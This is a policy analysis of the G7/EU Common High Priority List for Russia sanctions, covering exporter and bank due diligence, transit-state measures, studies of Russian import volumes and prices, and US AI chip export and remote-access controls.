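According to the European Commission's *Enhanced due diligence for operators manufacturing and/or trading with CHP items* (2025), exporters should first map which of their products and transactions are at risk, then consider how diversion could happen and choose measures to prevent it. These measures might include a certificate from the end user, references from trusted partners or extra documents from the customer. The suggested warning signs include a customer that shares its address with many other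 companies or whose chief executive is never available to talk. None of these checks is compulsory in every case. The law asks exporters to act "proportionately to their nature and size", so a small distributor can do less than a chip manufacturer.

This flexibility keeps costs down but makes it hard for an exporter to know when it has done enough. The Commission considers a risk managed if the exporter's checks found no warning signs, or if the exporter dealt with those they found, so a superficial check could look successful because it found nothing. But if a listed item turns up in Russia, national authorities may treat the exporter's failure to check adequately as a breach of sanctions. They can also inspect companies routinely, without waiting for an item to be found.

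The Commission drew most of this advice from guidance it had published in 2023. At that time, an exporter that ignored the guidance broke no rule unless it also helped someone evade the sanctions. Since the end of 2024, an exporter has broken the law if it cannot show an assessment.

The EU has extended the duty only once in the 2025 and 2026 packages examined here.

In February 2025, the sixteenth sanctions package added two codes that are not on the CHPL, covering petrol-engine generators and certain electrical switches. Investigators had found such parts in Iranian and Chinese drones that Russia used. Exporters had until 26 May 2025 to include the codes in their procedures. The packages of April and July 2026 did not change Article 12g or Article 12gb.

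The eighteenth package, in July 2025, gave governments a new power over individual sales. According to Chambers' *The EU's 18th sanctions package against Russia and Belarus*, if an authority tells an exporter that goods from a long list of militarily useful products may end up in Russia, the exporter needs permission to send them to any non-EU country. The power resembles an American "is informed" letter. Cassidy Levy Kent's *The EU Adopts 18th Sanctions Package* notes that member states can choose whether to use it, so a trader blocked in one member state could try a supplier in another.

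The UK and Japan attach fewer legal duties to the list, and neither has a direct counterpart to the EU's compulsory clause. British banks have had to report suspected breaches of trade sanctions since October 2024, whether or not the goods are on the CHPL.

### What a bank can see

Banks, unlike customs officers, see the payment and not the goods. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once it receives certain documents, such as an invoice and a bill of lading, so its staff have a reason to read them. But most international trade runs on open account, where the seller ships the goods, sends an invoice and waits for a transfer. The bank then sees two names, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. BIS says that HS codes can be found on invoices, packing slips and airway bills, but the bank usually receives none of these documents in an open-account sale.

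American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's FinCEN unit, a duty much older than the CHPL. When FinCEN and BIS published the nine codes in May 2023, they described warning signs for banks and asked them to put a standard search term in any report about Russian evasion, so that investigators could find it. Banks therefore have no duty to search their payments for listed codes such as 8542.31. FinCEN counted 333 reports on suspected evasion of the Russia export controls between June 2022 and July 2023, covering close to $1 billion in transactions.

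American export rules forbid anyone to finance a shipment that they know to be illegal. In October 2024, BIS gave banks further advice, recommending that they check their customers against BIS's own lists and the companies in the Trade Integrity Project. This is more realistic than looking for goods, because a bank doesn't see the goods but does have its customers' names, addresses and payment histories. It can notice, for example, that a furniture importer has begun paying chip distributors.

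The EU expects something similar. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Key Updates on the Enhanced Due Diligence and Circumvention Requirements*, the Commission clarified in December 2024 that banks must screen open-account payments for breaches of trade sanctions, although they do not trade the goods themselves. The Commission also explained that, following a 2011 judgment of the EU's highest court, a person evades sanctions "knowingly and intentionally" if they realise that their action may have this effect and accept that possibility. A bank that notices a warning sign and processes the payment anyway could meet that test.

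Sometimes banks have no cross-border payment to screen, because businesses can settle international trades through domestic transfers. The Council of the European Union described this practice in April 2026. Suppose a Russian importer owes a foreign supplier the same amount that another foreign company owes a Russian exporter. An agent can arrange for the Russian importer to pay the Russian exporter, and for the other foreign company to pay the foreign supplier. Each bank then sees an ordinary domestic transfer. The Council banned dealings with agents that it identifies as offering such services, but a bank can apply the ban only if it recognises that one of them is involved.

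### The threat to foreign banks

American reporting duties do not apply to a bank in Bishkek or Shenzhen that has no American branch. The United States reaches such banks through secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for business that has no direct connection with the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14114 of December 2023 authorised the Treasury to sanction foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could freeze a bank's American assets or restrict its accounts with American banks. Without those accounts, it is very hard for a bank to handle dollars, so even a small bank could lose much more than it would earn from a few chip traders.

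The order covered transactions for certain sanctioned Russian companies, and sales to Russia of goods on a Treasury list separate from the CHPL, such as machine tools, bearings and electronic test equipment. Finished chips were not a category on the Treasury list, so the risk to a bank handling payments for chips depended mainly on who the Russian buyer was. In June 2024 the Treasury broadened its definition of Russia's military industry to include everyone it had sanctioned under the main Russia order, which made the risk harder for banks to avoid.

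The order also did not require proof that the bank knew what it was handling, which made it a stronger but less precise threat than the rules for exporters. A bank that cannot tell a payment for missile parts from a payment for washing machines may refuse both. This can slow the supply of listed goods, but it also hurts legal trade and does not show the bank which customers were smuggling.

The EU puts similar pressure on foreign banks by forbidding Europeans to deal with them. In April 2026 the Council lifted such bans on five foreign financial companies because they had closed loopholes and stopped the business that led to the bans. At the same time it banned dealings with four others, in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, according to Kinstellar's *EU 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026). These cases concerned payment channels to Russia in general, not the CHPL, but the five removals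 suggest that some banks change their behaviour to keep access to Europe.

### What transit states have done

The sanctions do not bind the governments of transit states, and several of these states trade closely with Russia. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia. Goods in one member state can generally move to another without a customs declaration, so customs officers in these countries cannot routinely check lorries bound for Russia.

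Kazakhstan responded in April 2023 by introducing an online system to track goods from the time they entered the country until they left. In October 2023 a deputy trade minister announced that Kazakhstan had stopped exporting 106 kinds of goods to Russia, but the ministry then denied there was a ban and spoke of export controls instead. Western officials wanted restrictions, while the government did not want to offend Russia, its neighbour. Armenia began requiring permits in 2023 for exports to Russia of microchips and some other electronics.

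Türkiye is outside the customs union, so it can stop goods at its border. In March 2023 it halted the transit of sanctioned Western goods to Russia, but Turkish companies could still import goods and then export them. After American officials warned of consequences, it changed its customs system in 2024 to block exports to Russia of CHPL goods that originated in the United States. Customs officers can easily apply a rule like this because it uses the listed codes, but it also depends on a declaration of origin, which a smuggler can falsify.

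When a government refuses to cooperate, the countries imposing sanctions usually list its companies individually. Hong Kong's government, for example, says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. In July 2026 the EU tightened export restrictions on 51 more organisations, some of them in China, Hong Kong, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to *21st package of sanctions*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

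The EU has had a stronger option since June 2023. Article 12f of Regulation 833/2014 lets the EU Council ban sales of named goods to a whole country if the risk of diversion there is systematic and persistent. The Atlantic Council reported that in February 2026 the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, went to Bishkek and complained that Kyrgyz companies were importing European metalworking machines and radio equipment purely to send them on to Russia. Two months later the EU Council used Article 12f for the first time, banning sales to Kyrgyzstan of machining centres (8457.10) and switching and routing apparatus (8517.62).

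Kyrgyzstan's foreign ministry expressed regret over the EU's export ban. According to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026), the ministry objected that the EU had acted while negotiations and visits were continuing, even though Kyrgyzstan had answered requests promptly. Campaigners thought the ban was too narrow, and Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026) called for it to cover all the key high-priority items.

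The campaigners have a point, since the ban covers only two of the 50 codes. A European company may no longer sell a machining centre to a buyer in Bishkek, but the ban does not cover computer-controlled lathes, which are in the same tier of the CHPL, or any Tier 1 chips. The EU may have kept the ban narrow to leave room for pressure later, or this may have been all that the member states would accept, since they must agree on sanctions unanimously. Kinstellar points out that the EU could apply the same analysis of trade data to other countries. However, the Council published growth rates for Kyrgyzstan without saying what rate would trigger a ban, so other governments cannot tell how close they are to one. The July 2026 package did not extend the ban to a second country.

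### One order, check by check

Suppose a distributor in Bishkek, founded in 2024, asks a company in Munich for 20,000 microcontrollers at €4 each, or €80,000 in total. The chips fit in a few boxes. They have an American brand and were made in Taiwan. The distributor says a local manufacturer will put them in electricity meters.

The Munich company finds that the chips fall under 8542.31, a Tier 1 code. It must check that the distributor buying them is not under EU sanctions. It may also search the Trade Integrity Project, but it finds nothing there because the distributor has not yet shipped anything to Russia in its own name. A search by address might reveal that an earlier company at the same office had shipped goods to Russia.

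Article 12gb requires the company to assess the risk. The distributor is new, its country is a known route to Russia, and 20,000 chips is a large first order. None of these facts makes the sale illegal, but the company needs a good reason to go ahead. It could ask for a certificate from the meter manufacturer and then telephone the manufacturer on a number it has found independently, though a less careful company might file the certificate without calling. The company's check is probably the best chance to stop the order, because the company knows the product, the buyer and the claimed use, and can still refuse.

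If the sale goes ahead, the contract must contain the clause against re-export. If the penalty is 50 per cent, the distributor would owe €40,000 for breaking it. The Munich company may also ask for the certification that BIS recommends, because the brand is American, but European law does not require it.

German customs sees the declaration next. The ban on sales to Kyrgyzstan does not cover HS code 8542.31, so the code alone is no reason to stop the shipment. The authorities could hold it if they had a specific warning about the distributor.

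The Munich company's bank receives €80,000 with the reference "invoice 1047". If the money comes from the distributor's own account, the bank has little reason to question it, but if it comes from an unrelated company in Dubai, the bank should ask why. A payment in dollars would normally pass through a bank in the United States, which would have to report it if it looked suspicious, but a payment in euros may not involve an American bank.

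Once the chips are in Bishkek, the distributor can truck them to Russia without a customs declaration at the border. Its local bank may see a transfer from Moscow and worry about secondary sanctions, especially if the Russian buyer is on an American list. The distributor could avoid alerting the bank by having an agent settle the debt without a payment from Russia.

Two years later, investigators might find one of the chips in a missile. If its markings identify the production batch, the manufacturer's records might lead them to the Munich company, but the markings on ordinary chips often don't. If investigators do reach the company, the authorities can ask for its risk assessment. The company has a reasonable defence if it recorded a call to the meter manufacturer, but may have broken EU law if it kept only an unchecked certificate. It could also sue the distributor for the €40,000 penalty,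 if the distributor still exists.

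## What happened to Russia's imports of listed items

Russia imports fewer listed goods than it did before the invasion, buys most of them from China, and often pays more for them. Researchers disagree about how much imports fell. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the CHPL from that of the export bans, which began more than a year earlier.

### How much trade is left

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after the invasion, so researchers mostly add up what other countries report sending there. These "mirror statistics" leave out countries that report late or not at all. They also show only the last leg of a journey, so a German chip that reaches Russia through Hong Kong usually counts as an export from Hong Kong.

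The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied this method to all 50 codes. It used the exports that 51 countries and Hong Kong reported to the UN's Comtrade database and adjusted them for inflation. According to GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), exports of listed goods to Russia fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023, still a third below the 2021 level. The increase in 2023 came from Tiers 3 and 4, while exports in Tiers 1 and 2 kept falling.

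The KSE Institute's quarterly trackers continue the series into 2025. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) combined Comtrade data with China's customs statistics and found that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. The countries with usable data normally account for 97 to 98 per cent of all Russian imports, but the gaps may matter more for smuggled goods. The United Arab Emirates reports no product-level data, and the KSE Institute had traced about 5 per cent of Russia's listed imports in 2023 to it.

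An older figure from the same institute is much less encouraging. KSE Institute (2024) put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent below the level before the sanctions. That is about $880 million a month, compared with roughly $680 million in GAO's figures for the same year, even though the list had fewer codes at the time of the institute's count. The most likely reason for the gap is a difference in data sources. Until 2023, researchers could obtain fairly complete Russian customs records of individual shipments through unofficial channels. Risinger and colleagues compared such records with Comtrade and concluded that exporting countries, probably including China and Hong Kong, substantially under-report what they send. If the customs records are more accurate, much of the decline that the export statistics show for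 2023 came from exporting countries reporting less of their trade.

Two other studies looked at the same years. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) covered exports of machinery and electronics to Russia from 40 countries. The sanctioning countries in the sample sold Russia $2.4 billion of sanctioned goods a month in 2021 and $0.3 billion a month in 2023. The other countries' monthly sales rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion, so the total fell by 27 per cent. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a brief from the French research institute CEPII, used a commercial database that includes Russia's own declarations up to June 2024. It concluded that Russia's imports of "strategic products", defined there as the 50 codes on the CHPL, had risen in dollar value.

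| Study | Goods | Comparison | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 50 listed codes | 2021 to 2023 | Down 33% |
| KSE Institute | The official list of the time | Before sanctions to January–October 2023 | Down 10% |
| Risinger and colleagues | 50 listed codes | Before the invasion to 2025 | Down by more than half for an extended period |
| Korhonen and Simola | 443 sanctioned types of machinery and electronics | 2021 to 2023 | Down 27% |
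| Emlinger and Lefebvre | 50 listed codes | Before and after February 2022 | Up, by an unstated amount |

Most of the evidence suggests that Russia's imports of listed items fell sharply in 2022 and then partly recovered, but estimates of the recovery vary with the records used. Russia's needs were also growing. GAO cites estimates that military spending rose from 3.6 per cent of Russia's GDP in 2021 to 7.1 per cent in 2024, so its factories could have run short of these items even if imports had held steady.

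### Who replaced the Western suppliers

Direct exports of listed items from the sanctions coalition to Russia have almost disappeared. Korhonen and Simola found that sanctioning countries' exports of high-priority battlefield items to Russia were 98 per cent lower in December 2023 than in February 2022, while their exports of luxury goods had fallen by 67 per cent. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito 2026), a paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, uses a regression on annual data from 2019 to 2024 for about 5,200 products. It compares EU sales of a product to Russia with EU sales of the same product to other countries, before and after 2022. Ito estimates that the embargo reduced sales to Russia by 93 per cent for the CHPL codes and by 73 per cent for sanctioned goods in general.

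Russian customs data show a smaller effect. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade Sanctions* that imports of banned product-country combinations, such as German lathes, fell by 55 per cent after the war began (62 per cent in an earlier version of the paper). Their figure covers all banned goods, most of which are not on the CHPL. Customs records also tend to state where a product was made, so a German lathe bought through Türkiye may still count as German. That could explain part of the difference from Ito's estimate.

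*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) estimates that China's share of Russia's listed imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent. The change varied considerably by product. In 2021 Russia bought static converters, the power-supply parts under code 8504.40, about equally from China and the coalition. By 2023 Chinese suppliers had replaced nearly all of the coalition's volume. For parts of radio, radar and display equipment (8529.90), China's share doubled to 81 per cent only because other suppliers left, even though the value of China's own sales fell by more than half.

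Chips were harder to replace. Before the war, Russia bought most of its Tier 1 goods from the Netherlands, typically for about $20 million a month. In December 2021 it bought $63 million worth from there, which looks like stockpiling. Hong Kong is now the largest source, but Risinger and colleagues found that its monthly sales barely replace the Dutch supply alone. Many of the chips it sends may be Western ones that traders resold at a higher price.

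Emlinger and Lefebvre measured substitution for each product with a compensation rate, which is the increase in the volume Russia buys from non-sanctioning countries divided by the decrease in the volume it buys from sanctioning countries. At 100 per cent, the new suppliers have fully replaced the old ones. By 2023, this had happened for 73 per cent of the CHPL codes, compared with 37 per cent of all sanctioned products. This is some evidence against the idea that a priority list makes goods harder to get. However, the measure gives every code the same weight, so a few large codes without full replacement, such as those for chips, could outweigh dozens of small ones. It also doesn't capture quality. Before the war, Russia paid on average 78 per cent more for a product from a sanctioning country than for the same type of product from elsewhere, which suggests that many of the replacements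 are worse.

Substitution differs from rerouting, in which a Western product still reaches Russia through a third country. Ito tested for rerouting by checking whether a country that imported more of a product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. For CHPL goods the link was weak. When India's imports from the EU rose by 10 per cent, its exports to Russia rose by about 0.9 per cent. The rise was 0.8 per cent for Türkiye, 0.3 per cent for China and 0.2 per cent for Kazakhstan, and there was no measurable link for Azerbaijan. Ito concluded that new suppliers undermined the embargo much more than rerouting did.

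That conclusion holds for goods shipped from the EU, but many Western-branded chips never pass through Europe or the United States. According to a State Department analysis cited by GAO, most listed goods from the largest American and European companies were made in China or shipped from there before they reached Russia. Between the invasion and January 2024, Chinese intermediaries supplied Russia with more than $2.3 billion of listed goods made by coalition producers, or about $100 million a month. That was between a tenth and a seventh of Russia's listed imports at the time. A test based on EU exports would miss most of this trade.

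Risinger and Hilgenstock found little sign in the statistics of large-scale rerouting through Russia's neighbours, except for network equipment under code 8517.62. Exports of this equipment from Sweden, the United States and Latvia to members of the Eurasian customs union rose after the invasion. The EU later stopped sales to Kyrgyzstan of goods under this code and one other.

The trade in tapered roller bearings, used in heavy vehicles, shows how such routes shift. *Data under the lens* (2025), by OSW, a Warsaw research centre on Eastern Europe, reports that European exports of these bearings to Kazakhstan rose drastically in 2022, mainly from Estonia and Germany. Estonia cut its exports after January 2024, and France became a more prominent supplier. Germany and France were still exporting steadily at the end of 2024.

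### What Russia pays

Higher prices hurt Russia even when it gets the goods. They are hard to measure because trade statistics give only the total value and quantity under each code. If Russia switches from cheap bearings to expensive ones within the same code, the average price rises even though no seller has raised prices.

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated a monthly price for each listed product and capped extreme values at the 90th percentile of world prices. They then divided the price Russia paid by the price other buyers paid and averaged the results, weighted by quantity. A premium of 100 per cent means Russia paid double. For Chinese goods, the premium reached about 300 per cent in 2025, so Russia was paying roughly four times what China's other customers paid. For goods from all suppliers, it stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently.

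These two numbers can both be right, even though most of the goods come from China, because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China sells a bearing to other customers for $1 and to Russia for $4. Russia's premium over China's other customers is 300 per cent. If buyers around the world pay $3 on average, because many of them choose more expensive German or Japanese bearings, Russia's premium over the world price is only 33 per cent. The overall figure is also low because Russia paid its non-Chinese suppliers less than the world price for Tier 2 goods and only slightly more for Tier 3.A goods. These are the two tiers with the highest value of trade.

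The premium on Chinese goods was smallest in Tiers 1 and 2, which contain the parts Russia most needs for its weapons. It was large for the computer-controlled machine tools in Tier 4.B, where it rose from a modest level before the war to nearly 300 per cent. Russia used to buy almost all of these machines from coalition countries and now has hardly any alternative to China. It evidently wanted them enough to pay the premium, as Tier 4.B is the only tier in which its imports have increased since the controls began.

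Russia was already paying a premium for Chinese goods in 2021, so sanctions cannot explain all of the premium. Russian factories may simply order better models than China's average customer does. Risinger and Hilgenstock also warn that the results depend heavily on choices such as how to treat outliers, and they make no claim about cause.

Emlinger and Lefebvre tried to estimate the effect of the war. They compared the price of a product from a given country when sold to Russia with its price when sold elsewhere, before and after February 2022. The price that Russian importers paid rose by 122 per cent for CHPL goods from non-sanctioning countries, and by 22 per cent for all goods from those countries.

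The brief attributes most of the rise in Russia's import prices to sellers' higher margins, which is correct for Russian imports as a whole. For the listed goods, however, the estimates in its appendix suggest that transport, insurance and other delivery costs contributed at least as much as higher margins. Exporters' own prices for these goods rose by about 45 per cent, and the gap between the exporter's price and the price at the Russian border widened by 53 per cent. The two effects multiply (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.2). Some of the wider gap may reflect false declarations rather than delivery costs, because it is calculated by comparing Russian import declarations with foreign export declarations. If exporters understated the value of sensitive shipments, delivery would look more expensive than it was.

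The most widely quoted price estimate comes from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) used detailed data on other countries' exports to Russia and found that the prices of sanctioned goods had risen, "often drastically", even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. Press reports put the price increase for Chinese goods at 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024 and contrasted it with a 9 per cent increase, but they differed on what the 9 per cent measured. *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) described it as the rise in what Russia paid other countries for sanctioned goods. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) and *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* (Ukrinform) described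 it as the rise in what China charged its other customers for similar goods.

The second reading is more likely. Korhonen and Simola first pool all exporting countries and then examine China and Türkiye separately, and a Chinese price is easiest to interpret when compared with what China charges other countries. The first reading also fits poorly with other findings. Ma reports that Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25 to 55 per cent relative to other exports, and the CEPII brief lists Türkiye and India among the countries that raised their prices to Russia the most. If the second reading is right, Chinese prices to Russia rose by about 72 per cent relative to Chinese prices to other countries (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72).

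The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent from 2021 to 2024, but the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so the average price doubled. The price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled. The Bank of Finland took such cases as evidence that sanctions had limited Russia's access to critical goods. But Russia also began to buy many more Tier 3.B goods, which include bearings, from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, so China's figures alone are not enough to support that conclusion. Risinger and colleagues think it likely that Russia's total imports in that tier have hardly fallen.

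The US Commerce Department estimated that higher costs left Russia's 2023 imports of critical goods $5 billion below what it probably wanted to import. The estimate depends on an assumption about what Russia wanted, which nobody outside Russia can check. Still, the gap is large compared with GAO's figure of $8.2 billion for Russia's imports of all listed goods that year.

### The Indian surge of 2024

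In 2023 India sold Russia between about $1 million and $10 million of Tier 3.A electronic goods in an average month. According to Risinger and colleagues, monthly sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, which made India the second-largest supplier after China. In September they fell to $7 million.

In July, between those two peaks, the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association, warning of consequences for banks that handled payments for sensitive goods going to Russia. Risinger and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to this threat and partly to efforts by India and Russia to balance their fast-growing trade.

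The timing is suggestive, but exports roughly doubled between June and August, after the reported letter. Banks may have needed a few weeks to change their procedures, and traders may have hurried to ship before they did. Malaysia's sales of Tier 3.B goods also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. A letter to Indian banks cannot explain Malaysia's decline, but the wider American threat to foreign banks, which the Treasury had extended in June, might explain both declines.

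If the threat did cause the fall in India, the effect was large, since $130 million in one month is nearly a fifth of Russia's average monthly imports of listed goods in 2023. The data don't show whether Russia then found the same components elsewhere. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a modelling study published by the Bank of Finland, also concluded that targeted measures against third countries had reduced Russia's imports of critical technology. That supports the explanation, though the study's result depends on its assumptions about how traders respond.

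By contrast, Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Chinese sellers charged Russia after the United States authorised sanctions on foreign banks in December 2023. Sellers made nervous by the threat to banks might have charged more for the risk. Pressure may work better on a country where the trade is new and banks have much to lose than on China, Russia's main supplier.

Ito's figures imply that Indian exports of CHPL goods to Russia were nearly five times as high from 2022 to 2024 as they would otherwise have been. Because the data are annual, the surge during a few months of 2024 could account for part of that increase.

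### Western parts in recent weapons

Investigators still find Western components in Russian weapons, including the Nvidia module in the S-71 missile and the American parts in the Kometa anti-jamming module. Ukraine's public database of components continues to grow.

These finds are limited evidence about current imports, because the database can also grow when investigators examine more wreckage or study older weapons in more detail. Older parts may also have reached Russia legally, so the production date is the most important marking for judging whether the controls work. The three-month-old voltage converter in the Shahed drone of April 2023 must have entered a weapons supply chain long after the bans began. But investigators found it a month before the first nine codes appeared, so it does not show whether the list works.

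Listed parts could also keep turning up in Russian weapons while imports fell, because weapons need only a small share of the listed goods. As an illustration, if Russia built 100 Kh-101 cruise missiles a month and paid $50 for each of the 138 parts in the Ukrainian database's breakdown of the missile, the parts would cost $690,000 a month. That is about a thousandth of what Russia spent on listed goods in an average month of 2023. Drones, artillery and radios add to the total, but a government that supplied its arms factories first could lose half of its imports and let civilian manufacturers bear most of the shortage.

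The controls could reduce the number of missiles Russia made only if its remaining supply of some essential part became too small, too late or too unreliable. Trade totals do not show whether that happened, because a shortage of one specialised chip could delay a missile even if Russia had plenty of everything else under the same customs code.

### Did the list make a difference?

The first nine codes on the list appeared in May 2023, after the fall from $12.2 billion to $7.3 billion, so the list should not be credited with that fall. Total exports of listed goods rose in the year the list appeared, but that doesn't mean the list increased the trade.

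The list seems more likely to have worked for Tiers 1 and 2. They contain exactly those nine codes, and exports of these goods fell in 2023 while the rest recovered. But the list may not have caused the fall. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, South Korea and Taiwan, two of the world's main chip exporters, kept selling Russia meaningful amounts of listed goods until early 2023 and then cut back. Most of that change came before the list. The governments had also put these goods in the top tiers partly because few companies make them, so Russia would have found them hard to replace even without the list.

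GAO found that the State, Treasury and Commerce departments had set no measurable targets for their Russia sanctions and export controls. Commerce, for instance, analysed how much the controls had raised Russia's costs but never said what increase it was aiming for. A State Department office had studied how well the export controls worked, but by May 2025 it had stopped for lack of resources. Officials objected that such effects are hard to measure. GAO agreed but thought the agencies could still set targets, such as a specific reduction in Russia's imports of CHPL goods. Commerce and Treasury agreed with its recommendation to set targets, while State agreed in part.

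Such a target would measure whether trade had fallen, but not why. It could also make the statistics less accurate, because governments under pressure to reduce exports to Russia have a reason to hide them.

A comparison between listed goods and similar goods that were banned but never listed would come closer to isolating the list's effect. The listing dates make this possible, because the partners added bearings and a few other goods in September 2023 and machine tools in February 2024. For each group, a researcher would choose unlisted products that were already under the same export bans and whose sales to Russia had followed a similar path until then. The estimate would be the change in the listed goods relative to the change in the others:

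Effect of listing = (listed goods after ÷ listed goods before) ÷ (unlisted goods after ÷ unlisted goods before) − 1

Suppose monthly exports of listed bearings from Türkiye to Russia fell from $20 million to $12 million after September 2023, while exports of comparable unlisted machine parts fell from $20 million to $16 million. Exports of the listed goods would have fallen to 60 per cent of their earlier value, and exports of the unlisted goods to 80 per cent. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so listing would have reduced the bearing exports by 25 per cent.

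Traders might distort the result by declaring a listed bearing under a neighbouring code that is not on the list. This would lower one figure, raise the other and make the list look twice as effective as it was, so the researcher would have to check whether trade under such codes jumped at the same time. Other measures took effect close to the listing dates and could also distort the result. The American threat to foreign banks came two months before the machine tools joined the list, and the EU's contract clause took effect a month after. The clause is arguably part of the list's effect, because it applies to listed goods. But the machine-tool codes are exempt from it, so comparing them with other listed goods might help to separate the clause's effect from that of the listing itself. The September group has seven codes and the February group five, so only a large effect would stand out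 from the normal monthly variation.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest is Korhonen and Simola (2024), which separates 33 high-priority battlefield items from 152 other dual-use goods. Its main estimates treat every restriction as if it had begun right after the invasion. Its further checks account for the different dates of the bans, but not for when each product joined the list. Its data also end in December 2023, seven months after the first nine codes appeared. Ito's study and Emlinger and Lefebvre's also treat the listed goods as a separate group, but both date the change from 2022.

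Korhonen and Simola's results differ from Ito's on whether non-sanctioning countries were more reluctant to sell Russia listed goods than other sanctioned goods. In Korhonen and Simola's data, these countries' exports of battlefield items grew more slowly than their exports of luxury goods and most other sanctioned technology, as one would expect if the extra attention deterred sellers. In Ito's estimates, Chinese, Indian and Turkish exports to Russia all increased more for CHPL goods than for sanctioned goods in general. Korhonen and Simola added up the value of trade, whereas Ito estimated an average change across products, so fast-growing products with little trade count for more in Ito's figures. Ito's data also include 2024. Neither result shows the effect of listing, because Russia already wanted these goods more than others before they were listed.

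Governments drawing up an AI hardware list could make the effect of listing easier to study by first collecting a year of trade data under the relevant codes, then adding already controlled items in two or three stages some months apart. The later groups would serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. Some goods would go without extra attention for a few months, but the governments would find out whether the list was worth the work it creates for exporters and banks.

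## What a shared list would add to existing AI chip controls

The United States already defines advanced chips, restricts their sale and, since November 2026, restricts who may rent them. Other governments have narrower rules. An AI hardware list would be worthwhile only if it gave the people who handle the hardware information that these rules don't.

### The American rules in December 2026

BIS introduced its controls on advanced chips, and on computers that contain them, in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened them, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added HBM. An exporter now needs a licence to send an accelerator, or a server that contains one, to China or any of roughly forty other countries, including Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The requirement also applies to companies headquartered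 in China, wherever they operate, and to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. Most buyers in Europe or Japan can receive the same chips without a licence.

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but its B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000.

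The conditions are strict on paper. The applicant must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The buyer must check its own customers, and the applicant must name any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, so there are few transactions to watch.

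The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so the rules for the same H200 can differ greatly depending on its route and buyer.

| Destination of an H200 | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai, shipped from the United States | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| A company in Shanghai, shipped from Singapore | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
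| A Chinese company's data centre in Germany | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| A Malaysian company in Johor | Licence |
| An American company's data centre in Johor | No licence, but the exporter must report the sale |
| A German company in Frankfurt | No licence, unless the exporter knows it will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

All four partners ban exports of every item on the CHPL to Russia, so an officer who recognises a listed capacitor on its way to Moscow has a good reason to stop it. If the item were an H200 on its way to Shanghai, the officer would still have to find out whether anyone has a licence for it.

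### The limit on rented computing

A company can rent accelerators abroad without moving them across a border. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and that it repeated this position in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import accelerators could therefore rent them in Malaysia. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments.

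An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS counts towards the limit. Measured in H100s, the limit is:

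12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

It takes 95 servers with eight H100s each to reach the American limit. Newer hardware reaches it with far fewer machines. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has a TPP of about 40,000, so a rack totals 2.9 million and it takes five racks to exceed the limit. The draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues would start monitoring clusters at 16 H100s, about 1/47 of the American limit, so a data centre could satisfy BIS and still be far outside the agreement's terms.

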